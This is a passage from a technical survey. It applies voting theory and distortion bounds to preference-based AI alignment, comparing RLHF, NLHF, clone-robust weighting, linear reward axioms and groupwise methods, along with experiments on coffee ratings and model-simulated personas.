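With no limit on drift, π and π′ can be any lotteries over the responses. The sum is then π's expected share of the vote against π′, so this is the game that defines a maximal lottery. In the example, NLHF always gives a, because a beats each rival. If the majorities form a cycle, NLHF mixes the responses in it. Unlike RLHF's choice, NLHF's doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, as long as each pair has enough comparisons to estimate the vote.

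If drift is limited, both models in the game must stay within the same distance of the starting model. There are too many possible texts to solve the game exactly, so developers approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself.

In the example, NLHF picks the majority's favourite, which 40% of people rank last, and RLHF picks a response that nobody ranks last. Which is better depends on how strongly people feel, which the percentages don't measure.

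### Choices that partly reveal intensity

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves how much average utility each method can lose. In its model, each person has utilities u between 0 and 1, which need not sum to a fixed total, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Each person therefore has their own Bradley–Terry model, whereas RLHF fits one model to everybody. The number of people tends to infinity, and distortion is the worst case over all populations, with average utility in place of total utility.

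The parameter β sets how reliably people choose. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if someone picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

This randomness provides information that an exact ballot lacks. A person who barely prefers x to y chooses x only slightly more than half the time, so vote shares reflect intensity as well as direction. But the logistic curve flattens out, so vote shares understate large utility gaps relative to small ones. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 51.2%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 99.3%. The second gap is 100 times as large, but its effect on the vote is only about 39 times as large.

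### The information limit

Because of this flattening, the votes can hide a response that a few people like very much. Suppose β = 5 and 2.47% of people value response a at 1 and all other responses at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When a is compared with any other response, the minority almost always chooses a and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits the vote evenly.

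The average utility of response a is 0.0247, while every other response averages 0.00975, so a is 2.53 times as good. But if each person makes only one comparison, the data would look the same whichever response had the higher average utility. So no method can do better than guessing, and with many responses a guess is almost always wrong.

To find the general formula, let q be the minority's share and let the majority's utility ε be small. The vote is even when

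$$q\left(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\right) = (1-q)\left(\sigma(\beta\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\right) \approx (1-q)\,\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}.$$

The ratio of average utilities is q/((1 − q)ε), which tends to

$$K = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

So no method can guarantee a distortion below K for every number of responses. K is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5, and close to β/2 for large β.

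If the same person makes two comparisons, a sophisticated method might find response a. Suppose people's choices are independent once their utilities are fixed. In the example, 25.6% of people who compare response a with two other responses choose it both times. When people compare any other response with response a and with a third response, 25.0% choose it both times. With enough people, this difference is detectable. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

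RLHF and NLHF don't use this information because they depend only on vote shares. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit K holds, however many comparisons each person makes, for any rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an alternative that loses every pairwise vote. This is a natural requirement for a voting rule, but in the example, a small change to the minority's size makes the best response narrowly lose every vote.

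### Why NLHF reaches the limit

NLHF's distortion is never higher than K. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues enclose the logistic curve between straight lines. Write κ = σ(β) − 1/2. For a person with utility s for x and t for y, the claim is that

$$\sigma(\beta(s-t)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\,s - \kappa\,t.$$

If s is at least t, the curve lies below its tangent at the middle, so the left-hand side is at most (β/4)(s − t). This bound is at most the right-hand side because κ is at most β/4. If s is less than t, the curve lies below the chord from its left end to the middle, so the left-hand side is at most κ(s − t), which is also at most the right-hand side.

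The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so we can average over people and responses. Then for any two models π and π′, the vote share of π against π′ exceeds 1/2 by at most (β/4)U(π) − κU(π′), where U is average utility.

Now let π be the NLHF model and π* the allowed model with the highest average utility. NLHF wins at least half the vote against every allowed model, including π*, so

$$0 \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi) - \kappa\,U(\pi^*), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi)} \le \frac{\beta}{4\kappa} = K.$$

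The proof holds for any number of responses, any choice of comparisons and any starting model, and for any limit on drift under which mixtures of allowed models are also allowed. If developers penalize drift instead of setting a fixed limit, the same bound holds when NLHF's result is compared with models that drift no further than it does.

This is a much stronger guarantee than any lottery can give with exact rankings and utilities that sum to 1, where the loss must grow like √m. However, it assumes unlimited data. Finite data adds an error, which grows if some responses rarely appear in comparisons. A very small β would make K almost 1, but people would then choose almost at random, and the error would be large.

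### RLHF without a limit on drift

RLHF without a drift penalty always gives the response with the highest Borda score, w. Using the straight lines twice gives a bound for it. Since w beats a randomly drawn response at least half the time, the average utility of the responses in the data is at most K·U(w). The best response o has a Borda score no higher than w's. Applying the upper line to w and the lower line to o gives

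$$U(o) \le K\,U(w) + (K-1)\,U(\mu) \le K^2\,U(w).$$

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | NLHF, exact worst case for many responses | RLHF without a drift limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, twice that of NLHF. If all responses appear equally often in the data, the bound of 2K that Alipour and Goyal proved for the Borda rule with noisy rankings also applies to RLHF. This bound is 5.07 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 10. In that case RLHF's guarantee is about half as good as NLHF's, a real but limited disadvantage.

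Public leaderboards of AI models raise the same issue. Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, also fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues conclude that another AI model on the leaderboard could be about β times as useful on average as the top-ranked one.

### How a drift limit can mislead RLHF

When RLHF has to stay close to the starting model, its guarantee can become far worse. It may be unable to select the response with the highest reward, and it then relies on how the rewards rank the others. The following population, with β = 5, is adapted from an example by Gölz and colleagues.

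| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

People prefer a to b 71% of the time. But they choose b over c in 3.6% of comparisons and a over c in 3.2%, because the 3% who love b nearly always choose it. If 99% of the responses drawn for comparison are c, the comparisons with c outweigh those between a and b, and the fitted reward is slightly higher for b than for a.

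Suppose the starting model gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c, and the limit on drift is log 2, just enough to move all the probability from one of these two responses to the other. RLHF moves nearly all the probability to b, whose average utility is about a sixth of a's. NLHF compares a and b directly and moves the probability to a.

The loss grows exponentially with β. For β = 10, we can shrink the minority to 0.02% and let the majority value a at 0.1. The ratio is then 500, if c is about 25,000 times as common in the data as a or b. By contrast, NLHF never loses more than a factor of 5.

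Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's loss has no limit for any β if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose everybody values response a at 0.01 and response b at 0. One person in ten values response c at 1 and response d at 0.5, and the others value both at 0. Nearly all comparisons are between b and c, c and d, or d and a. With β = 5, b beats c 45.1% of the time, c beats d 54.2% of the time, and d beats a 53.1% of the time.

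A Bradley–Terry model fits these three figures by adding the reward gaps along the chain, which gives b a reward 0.095 higher than a's, although everyone values a more. If the drift limit allows only these two responses, RLHF can end up with one that is worth nothing to anyone. This example is a direct calculation and has not been peer reviewed. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its comparisons aren't independent draws either.

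### The reply in defence of RLHF

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model, not from disagreement alone. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range. Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the starting model. They prove that the distortion grows like βB, ignoring logarithmic factors, in what they call a representative regime of the drift penalty. If the comparison data come from the starting model, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

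In the example with a, b and c, the bad case needs a very large mismatch between the starting model and the data. The fitted rewards put b only 0.048 above a, but c is 3.3 above b. For RLHF to move 95% of its probability to b, the penalty must be so weak that c's probability relative to b's grows by a factor of about e^201. After that growth, c stays unlikely only if the starting model gives it a probability below about 10^−89, although c makes up 99% of the data. If c started at even 1%, RLHF would use most of its permitted drift to make c more likely. Nearly everyone likes c best, so average utility would be only a few percent below the best possible. These figures are direct calculations for unclipped rewards, and neither paper gives them.

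The exponential bound therefore describes RLHF poorly when the compared responses come from the model in training. But NLHF's worst case is still better by a factor of at least two when β is large, because the lower bound of about β for ordinary RLHF also applies when the data match the starting model.

According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss under mismatch is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. However, B may not be small for long texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, so log ratios add up along the text. If another model wrote the responses and gives each token 1.65 times the probability on average, the log ratio for a 400-token response is about 200. Using comparisons of another model's responses, as developers may do to save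 money, is therefore riskier than "moderate" suggests.

### Noisy choices when costs are distances

For costs that are distances, Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add noise in a different way. In their main example, a voter ranks x above y with probability

$$\frac{d(i,y)^\theta}{d(i,x)^\theta + d(i,y)^\theta},$$

where a larger θ means more reliable voters. Only the ratio of the two distances matters, so multiplying all distances by the same number changes nothing. Someone who is exactly at an alternative never ranks it below one that is farther away.

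Noise reverses the order of several familiar rules. The table gives results for large electorates and θ = 2.

| Rule | Metric distortion with exact rankings | With noisy rankings, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | bounded for every m |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least of order m^(1/3) |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least of order √m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | of order m |

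Random dictatorship does badly because small chances of a mistake add up when there are many alternatives. Suppose every voter is 1 unit from o and 10 units from each of 99 other alternatives. In a direct comparison with any one of the others, o wins 99% of the time. But if voters draw their rankings from a Plackett–Luce model, o is first on only about half the ballots, so random dictatorship has an expected cost 5.5 times the optimum. Goyal and Sarmasarkar give a similar explanation for Plurality Veto's weakness, which is that it uses only the top choice and the lowest surviving alternative on each ballot. Rules based on pairwise votes combine evidence from the whole ranking.

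Borda performs worse as voters become more reliable. Once θ exceeds 2, its distortion grows like m^(1−2/θ), which approaches the linear growth of the exact case as θ increases. When comparisons are evenly spread, RLHF without a drift limit follows the Borda rule, so it benefits from noise in the metric case too.

These results also give a bound for maximal lotteries when there is a Condorcet winner. For θ = 2, if x gets at least half the expected vote against y, the cost of x is at most about 1.41 times that of y, compared with 3 times for exact rankings. A maximal lottery elects the Condorcet winner, so the 1.41 bound applies to it, but a separate proof would be needed when a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner.

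### Are maximal lotteries safe in both cases?

Maximal lotteries may work whether or not preferences are metric. They have a metric distortion of 3 and also reach the limit K for Bradley–Terry choices, although the second result depends on the noise.

In the earlier profile, one alternative, X, is second on every ballot, and the others, A, B, C and D, share the first places equally. X is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always elects it, and the loss is infinite if voters care only about their favourites. This follows from the definitions alone, and it agrees with a more general fact that Gölz and colleagues cite: every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has infinite distortion in this setting.

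| Intensities | How people choose | Worst loss of a maximal lottery | Best any lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | Exactly | 3 | Between 2.11 and 2.13 |
| Utilities between 0 and 1 | Bradley–Terry, β = 5 | 2.53 | 2.53 for many alternatives and one comparison per person |
| Utilities that sum to 1 | Exactly | Infinite | Order √m |

Noise causes the difference between the last two rows, since utilities that sum to 1 also lie between 0 and 1. With Bradley–Terry choices, X would lose if voters cared only about their favourites, as it would on a noisy version of the thousand ballots. For X to win with β = 5, every voter would have to value it at about 0.135 or more. If each voter also values their favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, A's average utility is 0.25, which is at most 1.9 times X's.

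So the guarantee depends on people who are nearly indifferent choosing nearly at random. Human annotators may not do this. If most of them decide close comparisons the same way, for example by choosing the longer response, a response can win many votes without being worth much to anyone. The third row of the table is then more accurate than the second.

When voters submit full rankings, a small change protects maximal lotteries against that case. The Truncated Harmonic rule can start from any lottery, and starting it from a maximal lottery gives a metric distortion of at most 3 + ε without changing the rule's utilitarian bound.

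The modified rule keeps its starting alternative with probability at least 1 − ε/6, so with Bradley–Terry choices its distortion is at most K/(1 − ε/6). For ε = 1 and β = 5 the bound is 3.04, compared with 2.53 for the maximal lottery alone. This combination has not been peer reviewed. It also requires a list of every alternative that a randomly drawn voter prefers to the starting one, which the single comparisons developers usually collect don't provide.

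## What changes when the alternatives are model responses

An election has a short list of alternatives, and voters can rank all of them. A language model can give almost any text as a response, and each annotator usually compares only two responses. Developers also need rewards for responses that nobody has compared. The two-case rules, Pruned Plurality Veto and the Truncated Harmonic rule, were not designed for these conditions.

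### More responses than people

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of just 20 tokens, most of them gibberish. Plurality Veto's metric distortion bound of 3 still holds with this many alternatives, but utilitarian bounds of order m² or √m, where m is the number of alternatives, become too large to be useful.

The number of people, n, then sets the limit. Random dictatorship loses at most a factor of n, because everyone likes their own favourite at least as much as the response that is best overall. If everyone has a different favourite, no lottery can do much better. Any lottery must give at least one favourite a probability of 1/n or less, and the person who prefers it may put their one point of utility on it while everybody else spreads theirs over all 10^94 responses. For a model with 100 million users, the guarantee is only that the loss is at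 most a factor of 100 million.

Pruning also has no effect, as in any election with too few voters per alternative.

Developers therefore have to shorten the list, for example by sampling ten responses to each prompt and choosing among those. With ten responses and ε = 1, the utilitarian bound is 700 for Pruned Plurality Veto and 56 for the Truncated Harmonic rule, compared with 32 for random dictatorship. But these bounds are relative only to the best of the ten, and all ten may be poor.

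A reward model shortens the list of alternatives in another way, because it scores each response using only a set of numerical features, called an embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that responses with identical features must get the same reward, so the embedding determines how many distinct alternatives there are.

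In one paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the vote. The reward can't reflect people's preference between two responses if they have the same features, and if all three have different features, no set of rewards can fit the cycle. In the paper's experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

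The guarantees are easier to use if people choose among a few written principles for the model to follow. People can rank five principles, so both rules can be applied as defined. However, the guarantees then cover satisfaction with the principle, not with the responses of a model trained on it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, instead treat the principles as voters, each ranking responses by how well they follow it. A principle has no welfare, so distortion has no obvious meaning here. But it still makes sense to require a higher reward for a response that is both more helpful and less toxic than another.

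### What developers would have to ask

Even with a short list, no deterministic two-case rule can limit the utilitarian loss using only single comparisons. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair is tied, as it would be if the annotators were split the same way with a or c in second place instead of b. Whichever response the rule picks could therefore be everyone's second choice and worth nothing to anyone, while the other two have value.

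A developer may need at least 22 comparisons per person to get a full ranking of ten responses from comparisons alone. Pruned Plurality Veto needs each person's favourite and then a veto from each person in turn. The Truncated Harmonic rule needs favourites and vetoes from everyone, plus one randomly chosen person's ordered list of the responses they prefer to the Plurality Veto winner.

A lottery can manage with comparisons of two responses:

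1. Draw a response w from a maximal lottery.
2. Draw a response Y uniformly from the list and ask one random person to compare it with w.
3. If they prefer Y, elect Y with probability ε/6. In all other cases, elect w.

The proofs for the Truncated Harmonic rule also work here if 1/m replaces the harmonic weights. They give a metric distortion of at most 3 + ε and a utilitarian distortion of at most 6m^1.5/ε, or 190 for ten responses and ε = 1. This rule has not been peer reviewed, and with ten responses its first step requires reliable vote shares for all 45 pairs of responses to every prompt.

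Random dictatorship needs much less feedback, since one randomly chosen person picks the best of ten responses. Its metric distortion stays below 3. A developer could repeat this with many prompts and train the model to imitate the choices. Over many prompts, the results for people would be close to the average that the guarantee describes. However, mistakes in people's choices would weaken the guarantee, and the theory suggests this training method but it hasn't been tested.

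### Copies can change the winner

Sampled responses often include several versions of the same answer, which matters because RLHF ranks responses by their Borda scores. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give an example in which a beats b with 64% of the vote, b beats c with 64% and c beats a with 55%. They then add an exact copy of c.

| Response | Borda score | After adding a copy of c | After reweighting |
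|---|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| b | 50% | 53.5% | 50% |
| c | 47% | 48% | 47% |

(As before, each score counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie.)

Although nobody's preferences have changed, copying the lowest-ranked response, c, makes b the winner, because b does well against c and now gets credit for beating it twice.

The last column uses Procaccia and colleagues' remedy, which gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The remedy then multiplies each comparison in the Bradley–Terry fit by the weights of its two responses. In this example I assume that a, b and c start with equal weights, so c and its copy each get half of c's original weight, and a wins again.

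The correction is approximate for near-copies. Procaccia and colleagues place three responses at corners of a square, and one of these responses has a weight of 0.375. When they add another response a tenth of the square's side length away from it, the pair's combined weight rises to 0.42. This increase is smaller when the copy is closer.

They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard fitting, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, but it barely affected the weighted version. They designed this case to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often copies distort real training data. Their proof also assumes enough comparisons of every pair, but each generated text in the experiment had only one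 data point. They suggest grouping similar texts to get more comparisons per group.

Copies can also affect the two-case rules. Suppose an answer is first on 40 of 1,000 ballots with five alternatives. Pruned Plurality Veto with ε = 1 keeps it, because the threshold is 28.6 first places. If a paraphrase takes half of its first places, each version has 20, the threshold falls to 23.8, and the rule removes both. Random dictatorship avoids this, because the two versions together have the same chance of winning as the original answer. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

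### How many people label each pair

Training on majority labels gives the Copeland rule only if each label reflects the majority of the whole population. With a few annotators per pair, the result lies between Borda and Copeland.

The number of people who label each pair of responses can change which response a model learns to prefer. In the previous section's example, 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a, so Borda elects b and Copeland elects a. If three random people label each pair, a response with 60% support wins the majority vote 64.8% of the time. The average scores are then 60% for a and 62% for b, so b still wins. With five people per pair, the chance of winning the vote rises to 68.3%, and a wins by 62% to 61%.

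Majority labels also discard information about intensity, since a 51% to 49% vote counts as much as a unanimous one. With Bradley–Terry choices, Alipour and Goyal's bound for Copeland is twice their bound for NLHF, which uses the vote shares.

### Rewards that have to generalize

So far, each response could have its own reward. To score new responses, a reward model must calculate the reward from features, which can break properties of the underlying voting rule.

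In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear social choice, the simplest case, in which both the reward and each voter's preferences are weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and many similar methods can violate two basic conditions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority votes form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, the fitted reward produces it.

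This example adapts their construction. Two voters give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3. A third gives detail a weight of −1 and accuracy a weight of 0. Each voter compares every pair of the first four responses, and the fifth is not in the data.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |
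| e (new) | 3.1 | 0 | 0.98 |

All three voters prefer c′ to c, but c′ gets the lower reward. The fit gives detail a weight of 0.32 and accuracy a weight of −0.09, although no voter dislikes accuracy. The comparisons make b's reward 63% of a's, while detail alone would make it 67%. The negative weight on accuracy corrects this by subtracting a little from both rewards, and no other feature is available to do so.

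The error between c and c′ is tiny, but it can be larger with a new response. Response e has slightly more detail than a and no accuracy. All three voters would prefer a, but e gets the higher reward. A linear reward could exactly represent the average of the voters' own weights, which is 0.33 for detail and 2 for accuracy, so the linear form alone does not cause this error.

Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They explain that disagreement between voters limits how large the fitted weights can get. The fit puts this limited weight on the kinds of difference that are common or large in the data, which in the example are differences in detail.

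This suggests changing the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards, but that no linear rule that uses only the winner of each pairwise vote can guarantee Pareto optimality. Their own rule satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. Among the responses that a linear reward can put in each position without contradicting a unanimous preference, it chooses the one with the most pairwise wins. The rule doesn't need full rankings, but it does need data on which preferences are unanimous, and a few comparisons per pair can't establish that for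 a large population.

The method in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) lets each response's reward deviate from the linear formula and finds the smallest deviations that satisfy both conditions. It has no deviations for new responses, so it can score them only with the linear part. A version that also penalizes errors in the linear part had 16.12% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting on a dataset about deliberation, which is a useful improvement but leaves most of the violations in place.

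Assuming that utilities are linear in the responses' features can make utility guarantees stronger. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* gives bounds that depend on the number of features, d, instead of the number of alternatives. To see how this is possible, suppose we choose the d responses whose feature vectors span the largest volume. The features of any other response are then a combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Total utility is also linear in the features, so if no response has negative total utility, the best response is worth at most as much as the d chosen ones together. Drawing one of the d at random therefore gives at least 1/d of the best response's total utility in expectation, even with 10^94 responses and without normalized utilities.

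A factor of d is still a weak guarantee when embeddings have a thousand features. The draw also favours extreme responses, which could be very far from everybody, so it has no metric guarantee.

### Two kinds of distance

Engineers can calculate the distance between two responses from their embeddings, as Procaccia and colleagues do for their weights. But the voting theorems use the distance between a person and a response, which nobody can observe directly.

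Procaccia and colleagues assume that a person's rewards for two responses differ by at most K times the distance between those responses. A metric on people and responses implies a similar condition, because each person must have similar costs for similar responses. But it also implies that nobody can be very close to two responses that are far apart.

That second condition often fails. One person who asks for a dinner recipe may be perfectly happy with either a curry or a pizza, while another loves one and can't eat the other. No metric fits both people's costs, as with Ann's and Ben's ratings earlier, and a good embedding of the recipes doesn't change that.

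Distances between responses are still useful for shortening the list. If every possible response is within a distance r of one on the list, restricting the choice to the list lowers each person's reward by at most Kr. However, the list may have to be very long, since dividing each of 20 features into two ranges gives more than a million combinations.

### The argument over transfer

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that distortion can't simply be carried over to model training. In voting theory, it makes sense to consider the worst-case hidden utilities because there are finitely many alternatives and voters, people report their preferences without noise, and ballots tend to cover all the alternatives, but none of these conditions holds for RLHF.

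One proposal keeps the underlying idea but treats a different quantity as hidden, namely the gap between the weights people give to features when labelling and the weights that reflect what they care about. For example, annotators might give too much weight to length while caring more about whether a response avoids stereotypes. A developer could then look for a reward that works well for every plausible gap. This addresses a weakness of the voting theorems, which assume that people choose what is better for them.

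Annotators may also be unrepresentative of users. Suppose 10,000 annotators stand in for 100 million users, and a rule has a metric distortion of 3 among the annotators. If they are not a random sample, the earlier bound on distortion with missing voters rises to 39,999. Random sampling avoids most of this increase, but developers would have to recruit annotators differently.

Another objection, which Halpern and colleagues stress, is that a reward model with good properties doesn't necessarily produce a language model with those properties, because training can amplify small errors in the rewards.

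Later work has answered part of Dai and Fleisig's argument. Gölz and colleagues prove a bound for NLHF that allows for noisy choices and any number of responses. The bound applies directly to comparisons, so where its assumptions about data and noise are reasonable, it is a better guide to training than the bounds for either two-case rule.

The theorems can also guide decisions about data when their numerical bounds don't apply. They give reasons to record vote shares instead of majority labels, to give near-copies less weight, and to include comparisons that separate accuracy from detail. A developer can test each change without assuming that preferences are metric or that utilities sum to 1. The two-case guarantees, however, require a short list of alternatives, the rankings or favourites that the rule needs, and people who represent those affected. A public vote on a few principles can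 meet these conditions, but ordinary RLHF on open-ended responses does not.

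## Experiments with human ratings and feedback

The bounds for NLHF and RLHF concern average utility, which can be high even if a minority is badly served. Suppose 90% of users value response a at 1 and response b at 0, while the other 10% have the opposite utilities. If a model always gives response a, the 10% get a utility of 0, but the average is 0.9. No single lottery can achieve a higher average, so the model's distortion is 1.

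One reply is that a chatbot can respond differently to different people, since user accounts hold settings, instructions and past conversations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turn this idea into a training method and test it on human ratings.

### One policy for overlapping groups

If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately in each. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to several groups and can receive only one response at a time. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, with few comparisons to train each one.

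The method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), trains one policy for a fixed prompt and a short list of responses. Developers name the groups in advance, and every user must belong to at least one. Each group has its own lottery over the responses and a weight, which training adjusts as follows:

1. When a user arrives, GLHF mixes the lotteries of all their groups, giving more influence to groups with larger weights.
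2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random, and the user picks the better one.
3. In each of the user's groups, it makes the lottery more likely to give the winner and less likely to give the loser, within the drift limit.
4. It raises a group's weight if the comparison suggests that the group's lottery would beat the mixture, and lowers it otherwise.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, no single allowed lottery beats it in the average vote of any named group. The argument that bounds NLHF's distortion for the whole population then applies within each group, so the same limit K holds for every group, with K = 2.53 for β = 5. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group.

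If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on K. The bound is much lower for groups whose members nearly agree. Suppose a group's best lottery gives its members an average utility of 0.80, and giving each member their own favourite would raise this to 0.85. With β = 5, the policy loses at most (K − 1) × 0.05, or about 0.077, so the group's distortion is at most 1.11.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. With six groups, four responses and a drift limit of 0.5, the published formula requires about 1.35 million comparisons to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no lottery beats the policy by more than 55% to 45% in a group with 14% of the users. All the comparisons must be for the same prompt.

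A guarantee that holds for every group may also fail for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally common kinds of user, all of whom value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first two kinds, and another contains the last two. If only the middle kind gets A, each group receives half the value it could have, but the population receives only a third. Developers can avoid this by naming the whole population as one of the groups.

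### Ratings of four coffees

Brodkey and colleagues took utilities from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted a rating of 1 to a utility of 0 and a rating of 5 to a utility of 1, with equal steps between. They reserved 375 respondents to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

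The comparisons were simulated from people's ratings. Each training respondent contributed one comparison between two coffees, in which the coffee they had rated higher always won, with ties broken at random. The learner received the comparison results and group memberships but not the ratings. The limit on drift from a uniform lottery was 0.5, so no coffee could get more than about 73% of the probability.

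Brodkey and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the respondents and measured utility on the rest, across 100 splits with 50 runs each. They recorded the distortion of the worst-served group in each run, then averaged the results. The table also includes their second study, described below.

| Policy | Coffees, worst-group distortion | Written answers, worst-group distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
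| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everybody in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Uniform lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffee drinkers as a whole, NLHF's distortion was 1.005, so it was almost as good as the best single lottery. But its worst-served group did worse than it would have with a coffee drawn at random. This is an example of the minority objection in real ratings, and it can't be seen in the overall average.

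GLHF's distortion for everybody was 0.992. It can fall below 1 because the benchmark is a single lottery, while GLHF gives different people different lotteries. In this experiment, GLHF helped the worst-served group without lowering the average.

Raising the drift limit from 0.05 to 1, which gave the learners more freedom, widened the gap. NLHF did better for the population as a whole but worse for older people, women and people with little expertise, while GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.110 to 1.072.

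GLHF also kept its advantage when the simulated choices contained errors. With β = 4, the worst-group figures were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. The proven limit for β = 4 is 2.07, but it requires far more data. At this sample size, the error term is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing for the smaller groups, so the experiment supports the method but does not test the theorem.

The ratio of 1.28 is not typical of groups in general. Brodkey and colleagues explored the data beforehand and chose three of the groups partly because their preferences were contrary to the population's. They also didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. The size of the loss also depends on which rating is assigned zero utility. Average ratings of 3.56 and 3 give a ratio of 1.28 if a rating of 1 has zero utility, but 1.19 if zero utility is set at a rating of 0.

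### Ratings generated by a language model

The second study used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, rated each answer from 1 to 10 while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Brodkey and colleagues collected 104 ratings of each answer for each persona. They built each "pseudo-respondent" by combining one randomly chosen rating of each answer, and used 1,497 pseudo-respondents in the analysis.

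GLHF again did best, but such data can't show how much real users disagree. The persona descriptions introduced differences in age, background and taste, and the experimenters then defined the groups by the same attributes, so group membership was likely to predict preferences. Randomly combining ratings also removed any link between one individual's opinions of different answers, except what the persona explains.

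The 95% interval for GLHF's advantage over NLHF is narrower here (0.282 to 0.308) than for the coffees (0.151 to 0.253). This reflects how consistently one model plays its roles. More simulated ratings would narrow the interval further without adding evidence about people. The study is useful for checking that the method works on written answers. The uniform lottery does poorly because it gives a wrong answer a third of the time.

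### When the majority differs from the average

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) offers an alternative to personalization that keeps one reward for everybody but changes how developers fit it. The paper shows that standard fitting gives less influence to people who choose more reliably, because it weights each person by how variable their choices are.

In one of their examples, people judge responses by two features, which we can call accuracy and brevity. Half the population gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, and the other half gives them weights of 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. The first half has stronger preferences and so chooses more reliably, which makes its weights count less in the fitted reward. If the features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the first half's weights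 count only about two thirds as much as the other half's, and the fitted reward gives brevity about 23% as much weight as accuracy.

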